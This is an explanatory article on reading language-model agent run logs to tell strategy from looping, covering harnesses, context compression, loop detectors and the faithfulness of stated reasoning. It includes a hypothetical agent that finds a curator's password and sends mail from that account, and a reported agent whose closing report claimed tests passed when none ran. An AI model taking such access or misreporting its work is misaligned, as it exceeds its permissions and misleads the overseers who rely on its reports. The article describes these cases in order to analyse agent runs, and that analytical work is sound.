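# Telling Goal-Directed Strategy from Looping in the Run Logs of Language-Model Agents

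## What a run log records, and what strategy and looping mean

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, picks actions and other software carries them out. People give agents bounded jobs, such as fixing one bug, and open-ended ones, such as growing a business. Each run produces a run log, a time-ordered record of the prompts, the model's stated reasoning, its actions and their results. Research papers usually call this record a trajectory or a trace.

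Agents such as Claude Code and Codex now work for hours or even days. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) observes that agents in such long runs tend to fail and recover repeatedly before they reach any outcome, so a success rate explains little about how they got there. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent was working towards its goal or looping has to read the log.

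### How an agent works

On its own, a language model only takes in text, called its context, and continues it. It needs a harness to open a file or use information from an earlier call. The harness is the software around the model that calls it repeatedly, runs its tools and selects which history goes into its context. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also makes the harness responsible for recovering from failures and determining when the run may stop. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the aim as giving the model everything useful for the task at every step, and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

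Tools are functions such as web search, file editing or running a program. The model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. The harness runs the tool and adds the result, called an observation, to the context. A step is one model output together with its tool calls and their results.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the cycle that one harness follows. After loading the standing instructions and the tools, the harness assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the model outputs a final answer, the run ends. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, collects the result and checks whether the accumulated text has passed a size threshold. If it has, the harness shortens or summarises the history to fit what the model can read at once, a step called context compression, and then repeats the cycle. If a summary leaves out a failed attempt,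 the model may make the same attempt again, and the repeat can look like a new approach in the log.

Here is a short invented log. The agent's goal is "Get more people to come to the museum's Saturday talks", and it can search the web, read and write files, fill in web forms and send email.

| Step | Stated reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to know who comes now. | Read attendance.csv | 12 talks, usually about 14 visitors; two railway talks drew over 30 |
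| 2 | Railways draw a crowd. Find people who like them. | Search for railway clubs nearby | Three clubs; the largest has a contact form |
| 3 | Invite the largest club. | Submit the contact form | Server error |
| 4 | Try again. | Submit the contact form, same text | Server error |
| 5 | The form is down. A direct address would do the same job. | Open the club's newsletter | Secretary's email address on page 2 |
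| 6 | Write to the secretary. | Send email | Sent |
| 7 | Record this so I don't write twice. | Add a line to notes.md | File saved |

Steps 3 to 6 make up an obstacle episode, the stretch of a log from a failed attempt until the agent recovers, gives up or moves on to another subject. Step 4 repeats step 3 exactly, but this alone is weak evidence of looping because server errors often pass and most people would retry once. Step 5 is better evidence of strategy because the agent tries a different route to the same goal. The reasoning column holds text that the model wrote before acting, which can be a poor guide to what produced the action.

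### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Two programs made the open-ended kind of agent famous in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT (later AutoGPT) on 30 March. At about the same time Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, built BabyAGI after wondering whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could run a company by itself, according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*

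Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* follows a request for a vegan chocolate recipe through AutoGPT. GPT-4 first turned the request into a named role, RecipeGPT, with five goals. The harness added these to the standing instructions, along with a list of commands, and prompted GPT-4 to choose one. GPT-4 proposed a web search, and the harness ran it and saved the results. The harness then stored the exchange in a database, had GPT-4 summarise everything done so far, and put the summary in the next prompt. On the first pass nothing had been done yet, so the summary read only "I was created". The cycle repeated until the agent reached its goal or the user interrupted it.

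AutoGPT's standing instructions, which Weng (2023) reproduces, told the agent that its short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words and that it should save anything important to files. They listed twenty commands, including "do nothing" and "task complete", and required every reply to contain a thought, some reasoning, a bulleted long-term plan and a piece of self-criticism. Every well-formed step therefore contains a plan, whatever the agent is doing, so a plan in the log is not evidence that the agent was planning.

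BabyAGI was built around a task list. The user supplied an objective and a first task. The program took the first task off the list, sent it to the model with the objective and some stored earlier results, and saved the answer. It then asked the model to propose new tasks based on that answer, asked it to reorder the list, and repeated the cycle. No step measured progress towards the objective. Kahn reports that Nakajima's original version also did not execute the model's responses, so the "result" of a task was just more text.

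LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a documentation page for a version built with LangChain's toolkit, reports that without tools the program creates a list of tasks but gets no concrete results when executing them. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, Nakajima recalled giving the program the goal of making the world a better place, after which it started building a list. With a goal like that, it could keep adding tasks indefinitely. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) lists a related weakness, getting stuck in loops, among AutoGPT's significant limitations.

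### Four patterns in a log

Consequentialist strategy means choosing and revising actions because of their expected effects on a goal. (The term carries no reference here to the moral theory called consequentialism.) In the museum log it looks like this:

`Step 5: "The form is down. A direct address would do the same job."`

If the agent chose an action because it expected a particular effect, it should change what it does next when that effect doesn't occur.

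Looping means repeating an action or cycle of actions that yields no new information and no progress:

`Step 19: submit contact form → server error, as in steps 12 to 18`

An agent can repeat a command without looping. For example, it may sensibly check every minute whether a long download has finished. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) used looping as a reason to end a run, and its rule covered identical or nearly identical commands "without a significant change in the context".

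The actions in a loop can also differ in detail. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes a web agent asked to reduce a product's price by 10 per cent. The agent worked out the right price and entered it, but failed to save the change. It then reduced the price again and kept reducing it until step 30. A program searching for identical text might miss this loop because the price changes each time, but a reader who knows the task can see that the agent is repeating one action and moving further from the requested price.

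Task-list churn means adding, rewording or reordering planned tasks without carrying them out:

`Step 23: plan updated; "contact railway clubs" is now "reach out to railway enthusiasts"`

One such edit is harmless, but repeated edits are churn if nobody has written to a railway club. BabyAGI without tools is the extreme case, though the fault there was in the setup, which gave the program no way to carry anything out.

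Aimless activity means varied actions that serve no identifiable goal:

`Step 31: search "history of museum lighting" → ten results, none used later`

This is probably the hardest of the four to establish, because useful exploration can look the same until it produces a result, and the reader may have missed the connection.

All four judgements depend on what counts as a different action. It is useful to distinguish actions by their means, the route by which each is expected to reach the goal, rather than by their wording. An agent that searches for "railway clubs" and then for "railway societies" has used one means twice, while an agent that switches from a web form to an email address has used two. A reader who counts wordings will find variety in almost any log, because language models can usually rephrase easily.

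### The same end by varied means

The idea behind the contrast is older than computers. In *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890, the American psychologist William James compares iron filings with Romeo (James, 1918). Filings fly towards a magnet. When a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card forever without passing round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds a way round.

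James makes the same comparison under water. Air bubbles rising beneath an upturned jar stay lodged under its bottom, but a frog in that position explores until it finds the way down and out past the rim. "Again the fixed end, the varying means!" he writes. The filings and the lover behave alike until they meet an obstacle. Similarly, a run that went smoothly contains little evidence of either strategy or looping, and most of the evidence is in the episodes where the agent met an obstacle.

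Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), defined goal-directed behaviour by what would have happened in other circumstances. Over some range of conditions, the system's response must vary with its surroundings so that it still brings about the goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel and later the biologist Daniel McShea used two properties to describe goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity. In McShea's usage, persistence is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find such a path from many different starting points.

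These two properties are not enough to establish goal-directedness, because even a pendulum has both. It settles at its lowest point from any starting position, and does so again after a push. Nagel therefore also required that the variables involved be independent of one another. A pendulum fails this requirement because its restoring force follows directly from its displacement, so one cannot vary independently to compensate for the other. Similarly, if a harness automatically resends every failed request, an agent's log will show persistence that the model had no part in. McShea argued more generally that direction comes from a larger structure around the goal-directed thing, as a chemical gradient guides a bacterium. A harness that restates the goal in every prompt plausibly provides some of that direction for an agent.

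### The wasp that was supposed to loop

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of behaviour that looks purposeful until somebody disturbs it. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she returns it to the entrance and inspects again. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous a version by the engineer and writer Dean Wooldridge, in which the cricket was moved forty times and the wasp responded the same way each time. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that seems almost intelligent.

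Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, reviewed the experiments and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also described a second colony of the same species whose wasps learned to stop repeating the routine, some after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp that broke the routine after four to seven repeats. The largest test Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's from 1985, with 31 wasps and fifteen displacements each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the cycle, five gave up searching for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons.

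The repeated visit may have a purpose. Some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought re-entering was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the nest. Other experiments showed that a related wasp inspects several nests and, for a day or more, adjusts how much food she brings to each. Rigidity in one small routine is therefore weak evidence about the rest of an animal's behaviour.

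The same cautions apply to logs. A repeated step may have a function the reader has overlooked, such as confirming that a file still exists. Agents of one type may differ from run to run, as wasps of one species did, so a single log is weak evidence about the type. Keijzer also suspects that the story spread because people automatically sort agents from non-agents. If so, a reader should distrust a first impression that an agent is a mere machine as much as one that it is cunning.

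### What the verdict leaves open, and why it matters

James took the pursuit of ends by chosen means as the mark of mind. Yet he also reported that a headless frog with acid on its right knee will often wipe it with the left foot after the experimenter has amputated the right one. Some of his contemporaries inferred purpose in the spinal cord. Others held that mechanism alone explains why even voluntary human actions suit their ends, and James conceded that an outside observer might be unable to tell automatic acts from willed ones. A reader of logs doesn't need to infer a mind or settle that dispute to judge whether an agent's behaviour is strategic. Calling it strategic means claiming that the agent's actions depended on their expected effects and changed when those expectations failed. Whether the agent experiences anything is a separate question, which neither strategic behaviour nor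 looping in a log would settle.

In 2023, Auto-GPT by default asked the user to approve each command. Its README warned that without this check the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Running forever mostly wastes money and computing time, and a spending limit deals with it, but unauthorised actions call for limits on what the agent can reach.

Suppose the museum agent's email tool fails. The agent tries two other tools, gets errors from both, searches the configuration files, finds the curator's password and sends the invitations from the curator's account. It is pursuing a goal, but somebody who counts errors might mistake this for aimless retrying and add a retry limit without securing the password. Now suppose the agent submits one wrong password two hundred times because each summary of its history omits the failure. This agent is looping,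 though somebody might report a determined attempt to break in. It can still do damage, for instance by locking the curator out, but revoking access to the login page would probably stop it, whereas the first agent has already shown that it will look for another way in.

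## Preparing the log: what the agent saw and what its software supplied

A reader who saw only the actions of the agent with the wrong password would blame the model for a fault in the summaries. Before judging a run, an analyst should therefore work out what the model could see, what is missing from the log and what the harness did on its own, and then divide the run into obstacle episodes.

### What the model could see

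The best record is the exact text that the harness sent to the model before each step. Many published logs contain only what the model wrote back. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 184 failed runs from an older collection of such logs and concluded that developers could not reliably identify the cause of failure in at least 21 per cent of them. They then recorded 220 failed runs in full and had a language-model agent search each one for the step that made failure inevitable. Even with the whole record, the agent found the right step in only 30 per cent of runs, and this fell to 17 per cent without the inputs and the description of the system.

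Chen and colleagues captured the inputs by putting a small program between the agent and the model that saved every request and reply. An analyst who receives a finished log has to rebuild each input from the harness's code and settings, which is slower and can go wrong if the harness deletes text without recording it.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) explains that the default prompt formats of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two families of models that anyone can download, remove the model's earlier reasoning from each new prompt. The log may then contain a conclusion from step 12 that the model could no longer read at step 20, so working it out again at step 20 isn't looping.

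Context compression causes the same trouble on a larger scale. According to *Slipstream* (2026), harnesses now compress routinely, well before the context is full, so a long run may contain several compressions. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a web-research run in which a summary at a fixed interval erased four facts the agent had verified. Looking them up again would have been sensible, but it would have put duplicate searches in the log. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that after losing information this way, agents often repeat work until their budget runs out.

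Summaries also add things. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 prompts that agent systems use to request a summary, 21 of which included a request for decisions or next steps. They then studied 270 runs of one agent on tasks in simulated apps. Up to 67.7 per cent of the to-do items in its summaries had no source in anything the apps had returned or in the previous summary. After setting aside nine failures on faulty tasks, they traced each of the other 35 to the action that caused it. In 29 of those failures, the action carried out a specific entry in a summary.

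In one of these runs, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary changed this to an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. A reader who hadn't seen the summary would probably conclude that the agent had ignored its instructions. The user's request was still in the prompt, so the agent could have checked it. But when an agent carries out a to-do item carried over from earlier, the action is weak evidence that the model weighed the effects at that step.

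### What the log leaves out

Some harnesses hand part of a task to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context that returns only a short result. A single line reading "research complete" may stand for fifty different tool calls or the same call repeated fifty times. The analyst should get the sub-agent's own log or mark that stretch as unknown.

Reasoning is often missing from the log too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 coding sessions from real developers. Only 11.5 per cent contained any separately recorded thinking, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the logs held summaries of the thinking rather than the full text. If such a log lists only actions, the model may still have reasoned before acting.

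File dates, server records and sent mail are safer sources for filling these gaps than the agent's closing report. In the same sessions, reports referred to only 9.4 per cent of the actions. That is partly inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report contained four claims. A worse problem is that the further a run had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the actions. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests had passed when it had run none.

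### What the harness supplied

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), based on the source code of eleven coding harnesses, treats deciding when to stop and recovering from failures as jobs of the harness's main loop. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) reports built-in retry loops, test-and-repair cycles and separate planning phases among thirteen open-source harnesses, eleven of which combined several such patterns. Someone reading a log can mistake the effects of any of these mechanisms for a trait of the model.

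| What the harness does | What it can look like | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sends "continue" when the model stops | Refusal to give up | Had the model declared the task finished or impossible? |
| Resends a failed call | Persistence or looping | Did the model write anything new before the repeat? |
| Tells the model to change its approach after an error | Adaptation | Did the message name the new approach? |
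| Requires a plan | Foresight | Did later actions depend on the plan? |
| Enforces a step limit | Giving up | Did the model or the harness end the run? |
| Blocks or alters a call | A careless or pointless action | Does the call that ran match the one the model wrote? |

The "continue" messages matter a good deal in the vending-machine runs discussed later. Hooks do the blocking and altering. They are small programs that the harness runs at set moments, such as just before a tool call. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that hooks can constrain an agent without the agent knowing.

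*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives a clear example of persistence that came from the software rather than the agent. Its harness automatically retried failed operations or ran a harmless check instead, and these actions counted towards the agent's limit of 80 steps. In 102 runs with a temporary fault, every retry episode ended in recovery. In 101 runs where the agent's working environment failed permanently, the harness used both of its automatic attempts.

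Retries can also multiply. If a network library tries each request three times and the harness tries each call three times, one decision by the model produces nine requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that no layer retry what another has already retried, and that the harness display the true count of its re-asks, nudges, stops and cuts. Few analysts will receive a log with these counts, so they usually have to count model outputs and tool calls separately.

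The harness can also make an agent appear flexible. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a system that revises its own harness added instructions not to retry an identical command and to try a different approach when stuck. An agent that changes course under such instructions may just be following them.

The harness doesn't explain everything, though. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models under three harnesses on 58 chains of coding requests. Between 67 and 90 per cent of the chains got the same pass-or-fail verdict as they did under a minimal harness. But two runs can fail in different ways, so matching verdicts are only indirect evidence of whether the agent or the harness supplied the retries. Comparing agents is harder still because, as Rombaut notes, earlier log studies often paired different harnesses with different models. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral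 Traits of LLM Agents*, had a large enough corpus to remove average harness effects statistically.

### Cutting the run into obstacle episodes

Gao and colleagues' software splits each turn into an observation, a thought and an action, then groups the turns into sessions. That is a good start, but a session may contain no obstacle, so an analyst judging strategy should divide the log into obstacle episodes instead. If a failure is silent, such as an email that nobody answers, the episode starts when the agent could first have noticed it.

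Here is an invented episode from later in the museum run. At step 41 the agent submits a Saturday talk to the town's online calendar with the picture poster.jpg, and the site returns a file-size error because the picture exceeds 2 MB. The harness resends the request twice, gets the same error and adds its standard message, "Try a different approach." At step 42 the model writes that the picture is too big and saves a smaller copy. The harness then compresses the history into a summary that omits the copy and contains the to-do item "submit listing with poster.jpg". At step 43 the model follows that item and gets the error again. At step 44 it opens the folder to shrink the picture and finds the smaller copy. At step 45 it submits the copy, and the listing appears.

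| Field | Entry | Supplied by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Goal then in force | Get the talk into the town calendar | Nothing |
| Attempt | Step 41: submit poster.jpg | Two resends |
| Feedback | Picture exceeds 2 MB | "Try a different approach" |
| Next attempt | Steps 42–43: make a smaller copy, then submit the old file | A summary naming the old file |
| Feedback | Picture exceeds 2 MB | Nothing |
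| Next attempt | Steps 44–45: find the smaller copy and submit it | Nothing |
| Result | Recovery | Nothing |

The first row lists the smaller goal that the agent was pursuing at the time, because "get more people to come" is too broad for the analyst to decide what counts as a failed attempt. Of the log's four submissions of the same file, the model chose only two, and the summary had dropped the smaller copy before the second of those, so there is little evidence of looping. Step 42 is decent evidence of strategy because, although the instruction to change something came from the harness, the model picked a change that dealt with the cause of the error.

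### How far stated reasoning counts

An analyst can treat the model's sentence about the picture as the reason for step 42 only if the reasoning is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the action. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives a test for this: change a step of the reasoning that ought to matter and see whether the output changes as predicted. Nobody can run this test on a finished log alone, so the analyst has to rely on experiments with other agents.

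Mouseli and Moayedi tested an agent that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. They built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then gave the model the reasoning it had written for the other history in the pair. With the reasoning it had written for the locked history, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning from the unlocked history, it moved the file in 43 of them, even though the history in its prompt still recorded the lock. After the same swap, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs. When the lock changed partway through, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

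Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, got a similar result with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in a grid maze. When they transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the move that went with that reasoning a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for its original move, so the reasoning affected the action. They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a choice. The preferred move usually settled about halfway through, and almost always before the text announced a decision. In three cases the model chose to walk into a wall, even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the wall blocked its way.

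*Project Ariadne* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It forced an agent to start from a premise denying human-caused climate change, and the agent's final answer was nearly identical to the original. The model had presumably already learned that answer. Reasoning probably matters more when the right action depends on new facts, as it did with the locked files.

Written reasoning also omits some of what influences an action. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models identically worded hints about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Among answers that followed the hint, every model's reasoning was less likely to state the decision to follow it when the hint came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Agents get much of their information from tools,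 so an observation may have shaped an action even if the reasoning never mentions it.

Agents usually do what they announce. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and write each decision on a labelled line. The action contradicted that line in 0.7 per cent of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. A simple program that guessed the decision from free text gave a figure of 26 per cent for Haiku, largely because players mention moves they then reject. Haiku's main problem was in the reasoning before the decision. In about a third of the errors Wang could classify, it stated reasonable numbers and the right rule, then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Rombaut cites a 2025 study of three coding agents by Bouzenia and Pradel, in which thought and action disagreed in 0.5 to 4.8 per cent of steps, and these mismatches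 were strongly associated with failure.

Agents nearly always take the actions they announce, so a match between a sentence and the very next action proves little. It is better to treat stated reasoning as a prediction about the agent's later actions. Before reading on, the analyst writes down what the agent should do if its expectation comes true and what it should do if it doesn't. For example, if the agent says "The picture is too big," it should submit a smaller picture. If the site then accepts the size but rejects the date, the agent should leave the picture alone and fix the date. If it keeps shrinking the picture, the stated reason has failed as a prediction. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) has a useful scheme for recording simpler mismatches: the wrong tool, the wrong inputs, an announced call that was never made, and an unexplained call.

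When a prediction about the agent's behaviour fails, the analyst needs to check what the agent learned in between, because a strategic agent ought to drop a plan when new information warrants it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned 27.7 per cent of their planned steps on average, and that departing from the plan had no relation to whether developers later changed the agent's code.

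### Which runs to read

People usually share a transcript because something in it is funny or alarming. If an agent loops in 2 per cent of its runs, 500 runs will contain about ten loops, and any one of them could convince readers that the agent is hopeless. A single ingenious recovery could make them overrate it. One transcript can be enough to judge the run it records, but judging the agent requires all its runs, or a random sample drawn before anyone has read them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) similarly measures consistency across repeated runs of one task with identical context.

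If 30 randomly chosen runs contain no loops, the true share of runs with loops could still be nearly 10 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). It takes about 300 runs without loops to bring that limit down to 1 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues started with 345,667 runs and kept 27,803. They dropped runs that were very short or came from unidentifiable harnesses, grouped the rest by model, task and harness, and took at most 30 from each group, balancing successes and failures where they could. They also randomly split each model's runs on a task into two halves and compared their averages, to catch results that depended on a few unusual runs.

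That design suited a comparison of models, but it would distort an estimate of how often an agent loops. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of its runs and loops in half of its failures. It loops in 5 per cent of all runs but in 25 per cent of a balanced sample, so the analyst has to reweight the results to the true proportions of successes and failures. Dropping short runs is also risky, because it removes runs in which the agent gave up at once.

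## Finding repeated actions and cycles

Looping is the easiest of the four patterns for a program to find, and researchers noticed it early. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from AgentBench, an early benchmark for language-model agents, that agents hit their step limit mainly because they repeated earlier content.

Some programs that search for repetition compare only calls, some compare calls and observations, and some compare states of the environment. Each method misses some loops and flags some sensible behaviour, so an analyst should treat a flagged step as a place to start reading.

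### Matching calls and observations

Chen, Singh and colleagues define a loop as a repeated tool call that brings back the same observation. Their procedure is short:

1. Rewrite each tool call in a standard form, so that spacing and the order of the inputs make no difference.
2. Pair the call with the exact text of its observation.
3. Search all earlier steps of the run for the same pair.
4. Flag the step if the pair has occurred before. A run with at least one flagged step is a looping run.

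The rule flags a repeated call only if it returns the same result as before. The earlier call can be any number of steps back, so the rule catches cycles of any length as long as the calls and results repeat exactly.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) looks for runs of three or more turns in which an agent calls the same tool with the same inputs. This pattern occurred in 12.4 per cent of one model's samples and 28.9 per cent of another's. In the paper's example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. That is a loop if the agent kept walking into a wall, but ordinary travel if the scene changed each time. The rule counts both cases because it ignores observations.

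Some harnesses look for loops while the agent is still working. OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*, a documentation page for an open-source coding agent, lists five patterns that count as stuck:

- the same action with the same observation, four times or more
- the same action with an error, three times or more
- three or more messages from the agent in a row, with no user input or progress
- two action-observation pairs alternating for six cycles or more
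- repeated errors because the context is too full

The detector is on by default and can halt the run. It treats two actions as the same only if the tool, the content and the stated thought all match. It may therefore miss an agent that resends a failed command with reworded reasoning. It may also miss one that cycles through three different actions.

### Matching states

*TIDE* (2026) compares states of the environment, such as the arrangement of blocks on a table, and treats a run as a path from state to state. A cycle is a stretch of the path that starts and ends in the same state and visits no state twice in between. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one.

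A single cycle isn't a fault, since an agent may back out of a dead end and then take another path. TIDE counts a loop when the agent goes straight round the same cycle again, through the same states by the same actions. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that belong to these repeated rounds:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{\sum_{l_{ij}\in\mathcal{L}_{\text{loop}}}(j-i)}{\text{total actions}}$$

Here $l_{ij}$ is a cycle that runs from step $i$ to step $j$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loop}}$ is the set of cycles that repeat the one immediately before. The first round doesn't count, so an agent that makes the same failed move three times in a run of ten actions has a loop ratio of 2/10, or 20 per cent.

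The formula and the pseudocode printed with it give different results for an agent that steps left, right, left, right. Read literally, the formula counts overlapping cycles separately, so eight such moves give a ratio of 125 per cent. The pseudocode stores only the most recent cycle. By the time the agent repeats a cycle, an overlapping one has replaced the cycle it should match, so the program counts nothing. If the published ratios came from that pseudocode, they leave out back-and-forth loops and are too low. For new logs, it is safer to count each action once and to test the program on a simple left-right loop first.

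### Both rules on one log

In this invented part of the museum run, the agent has emailed the railway club's secretary and is advertising the next talk while it waits for a reply. Each letter stands for one state of everything the agent can change or look up: its files and logins, the noticeboard and the inbox. The run starts in state A.

| Step | Action | Observation | State afterwards | DeLoop's rule | TIDE's rule |
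|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check inbox | No mail | A | | Cycle |
| 2 | Save poster text | Saved | B | | |
| 3 | Check inbox | No mail | B | Loop | Cycle |
| 4 | Save listing text | Saved | C | | |
| 5 | Check inbox | No mail | C | Loop | Cycle |
| 6 | Upload poster to the library's noticeboard | Login expired | C | | Cycle |
| 7 | Same upload | Login expired | C | Loop | Loop |
| 8 | Same upload | Login expired | C | Loop | Loop |
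| 9 | Same upload | Login expired | C | Loop | Loop |
| 10 | Log in again | Logged in | D | | |
| 11 | Same upload | Poster received | E | | |
| 12 | Check inbox | No mail | E | Loop | Cycle |

Steps 7 to 9 are a true loop, because an expired login doesn't renew itself. DeLoop's rule flags them, but it also flags three of the four inbox checks, so it marks half the run as looping. TIDE's rule flags only the three uploads, for a loop ratio of 3/12, or 25 per cent. It skips the inbox checks because, although each one is a cycle that changes nothing, none directly follows an identical cycle. Neither rule flags step 11, where the agent repeated the upload after removing the obstacle.

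TIDE's better answer depends on the work the agent did between checks. If the agent had checked the inbox five times in a row, TIDE would have counted four of those checks as looping. TIDE can also miss the uploads. If the agent had added a new line to notes.md after each failure, each line would have changed the state, no cycle would have directly repeated, and the loop ratio would have been zero. DeLoop's rule would still have flagged the three uploads.

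The run reaches OpenHands' threshold for repeated errors at step 8 if the agent wrote the same thought each time. A harness that stopped the run there would have prevented the recovery at step 10.

Most logs don't record the full state, so an analyst has to reconstruct it. Using only the latest observation creates false cycles, because the agent can see the same observation, such as "No mail", after the rest of the state has changed. In its five text-based environments, TIDE treated two states as the same only if their text matched exactly. For agents that work from screenshots, it compared the images with a model and used a similarity threshold of 0.999.

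### Asking a model to find equivalent repeats

Exact matching can't show that two differently worded attempts use the same method, so a person or a language model has to read the log. In *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had the language model Kimi-K2 read agents' runs in a simulated household and a simulated science laboratory and list the repetitive steps. Under their prompt, a step counts as repetitive only if it is identical or functionally equivalent to an earlier one, follows negative feedback, brings no new information or change of state, and doesn't advance the task.

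The prompt includes a worked example. An agent finds a cabinet empty, closes it and opens it twice more, and the judge should list both reopenings. Later the agent tries to put a microwave in a fridge, learns that it doesn't fit, and tries twice more, the last time worded as "Try putting microwave in fridge". The judge should list both retries, but not opening the cabinet with a newly found key, because the key makes that a new attempt.

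The equivalent actions in this prompt differ only in spelling or phrasing, such as "open cabinet 1" and "open cabinet1", so they give a judge little help with two emails that make the same request in different terms. The prompt also lists frustration or confusion in the agent's thoughts as a sign of repetition, so a judge might flag a sensible new attempt because the agent complained. Xu and colleagues report no comparison between Kimi-K2's labels and a person's, so the model's error rate on this task is unknown. For open-ended runs, the judge would probably do better if it first briefly described the method used in each attempt, then compared the descriptions and quoted the feedback that should have ruled out the repeat.

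It takes less work to measure how similar the agent's successive thoughts are. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* used Jaccard similarity, which divides what two texts share by everything that appears in either. Consecutive thoughts more than 75 per cent alike occurred in 3.6 per cent of samples from the model that rarely repeated actions, and in 55.3 per cent of samples from the model that often did. The measure probably needs adjusting for each harness, because a fixed reply format such as AutoGPT's makes successive thoughts look alike even when the agent is making progress.

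### How often agents loop

TIDE measured 17 models on block stacking, a grid maze with holes (FrozenLake), Sudoku, household tasks in a text simulation (AlfWorld) and online shopping. The table gives results, in percentages, for seven of the models in two of these environments.

| Model | Maze: loop ratio | Maze: tasks solved | Household: loop ratio | Household: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
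| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4 | 12.0 | 0.9 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0 | 59.0 | 0.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 61.0 | 0.5 | 62.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7 | 99.0 | 9.5 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 80.7 |

The strongest models hardly looped and the weakest looped most, but looping did not reliably predict success for the models in between. Llama-3.1-8B rarely looped in either environment and still failed more than four-fifths of the tasks. Qwen3-4B spent almost a third of its maze moves in loops and solved 59 per cent of the mazes. TIDE concludes that infrequent looping is necessary but not sufficient for steady improvement during a run, which it measures by how early an agent solves its tasks. In the same table, the larger Qwen3 model looped slightly more in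 the maze, which weakens TIDE's claim that larger models in a family consistently loop less.

DeLoop's main experiments used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through many tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 300 of these tasks with a limit of 30 turns. With its full history available, the model looped in 29.0 per cent of runs. When the harness summarised the history beyond 4,096 tokens (word fragments), the model looped in 57.3 per cent of runs, and when the limit was 2,048 tokens, it looped in 64.7 per cent.

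Compression had a similar effect on Google's Gemini models. It only starts in longer runs, which contain more loops anyway, so Chen, Singh and colleagues also compared the same tasks with and without it. On those tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 33.1 per cent without compression to 61.9 per cent with it. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, with a rate of about 44 per cent in both cases.

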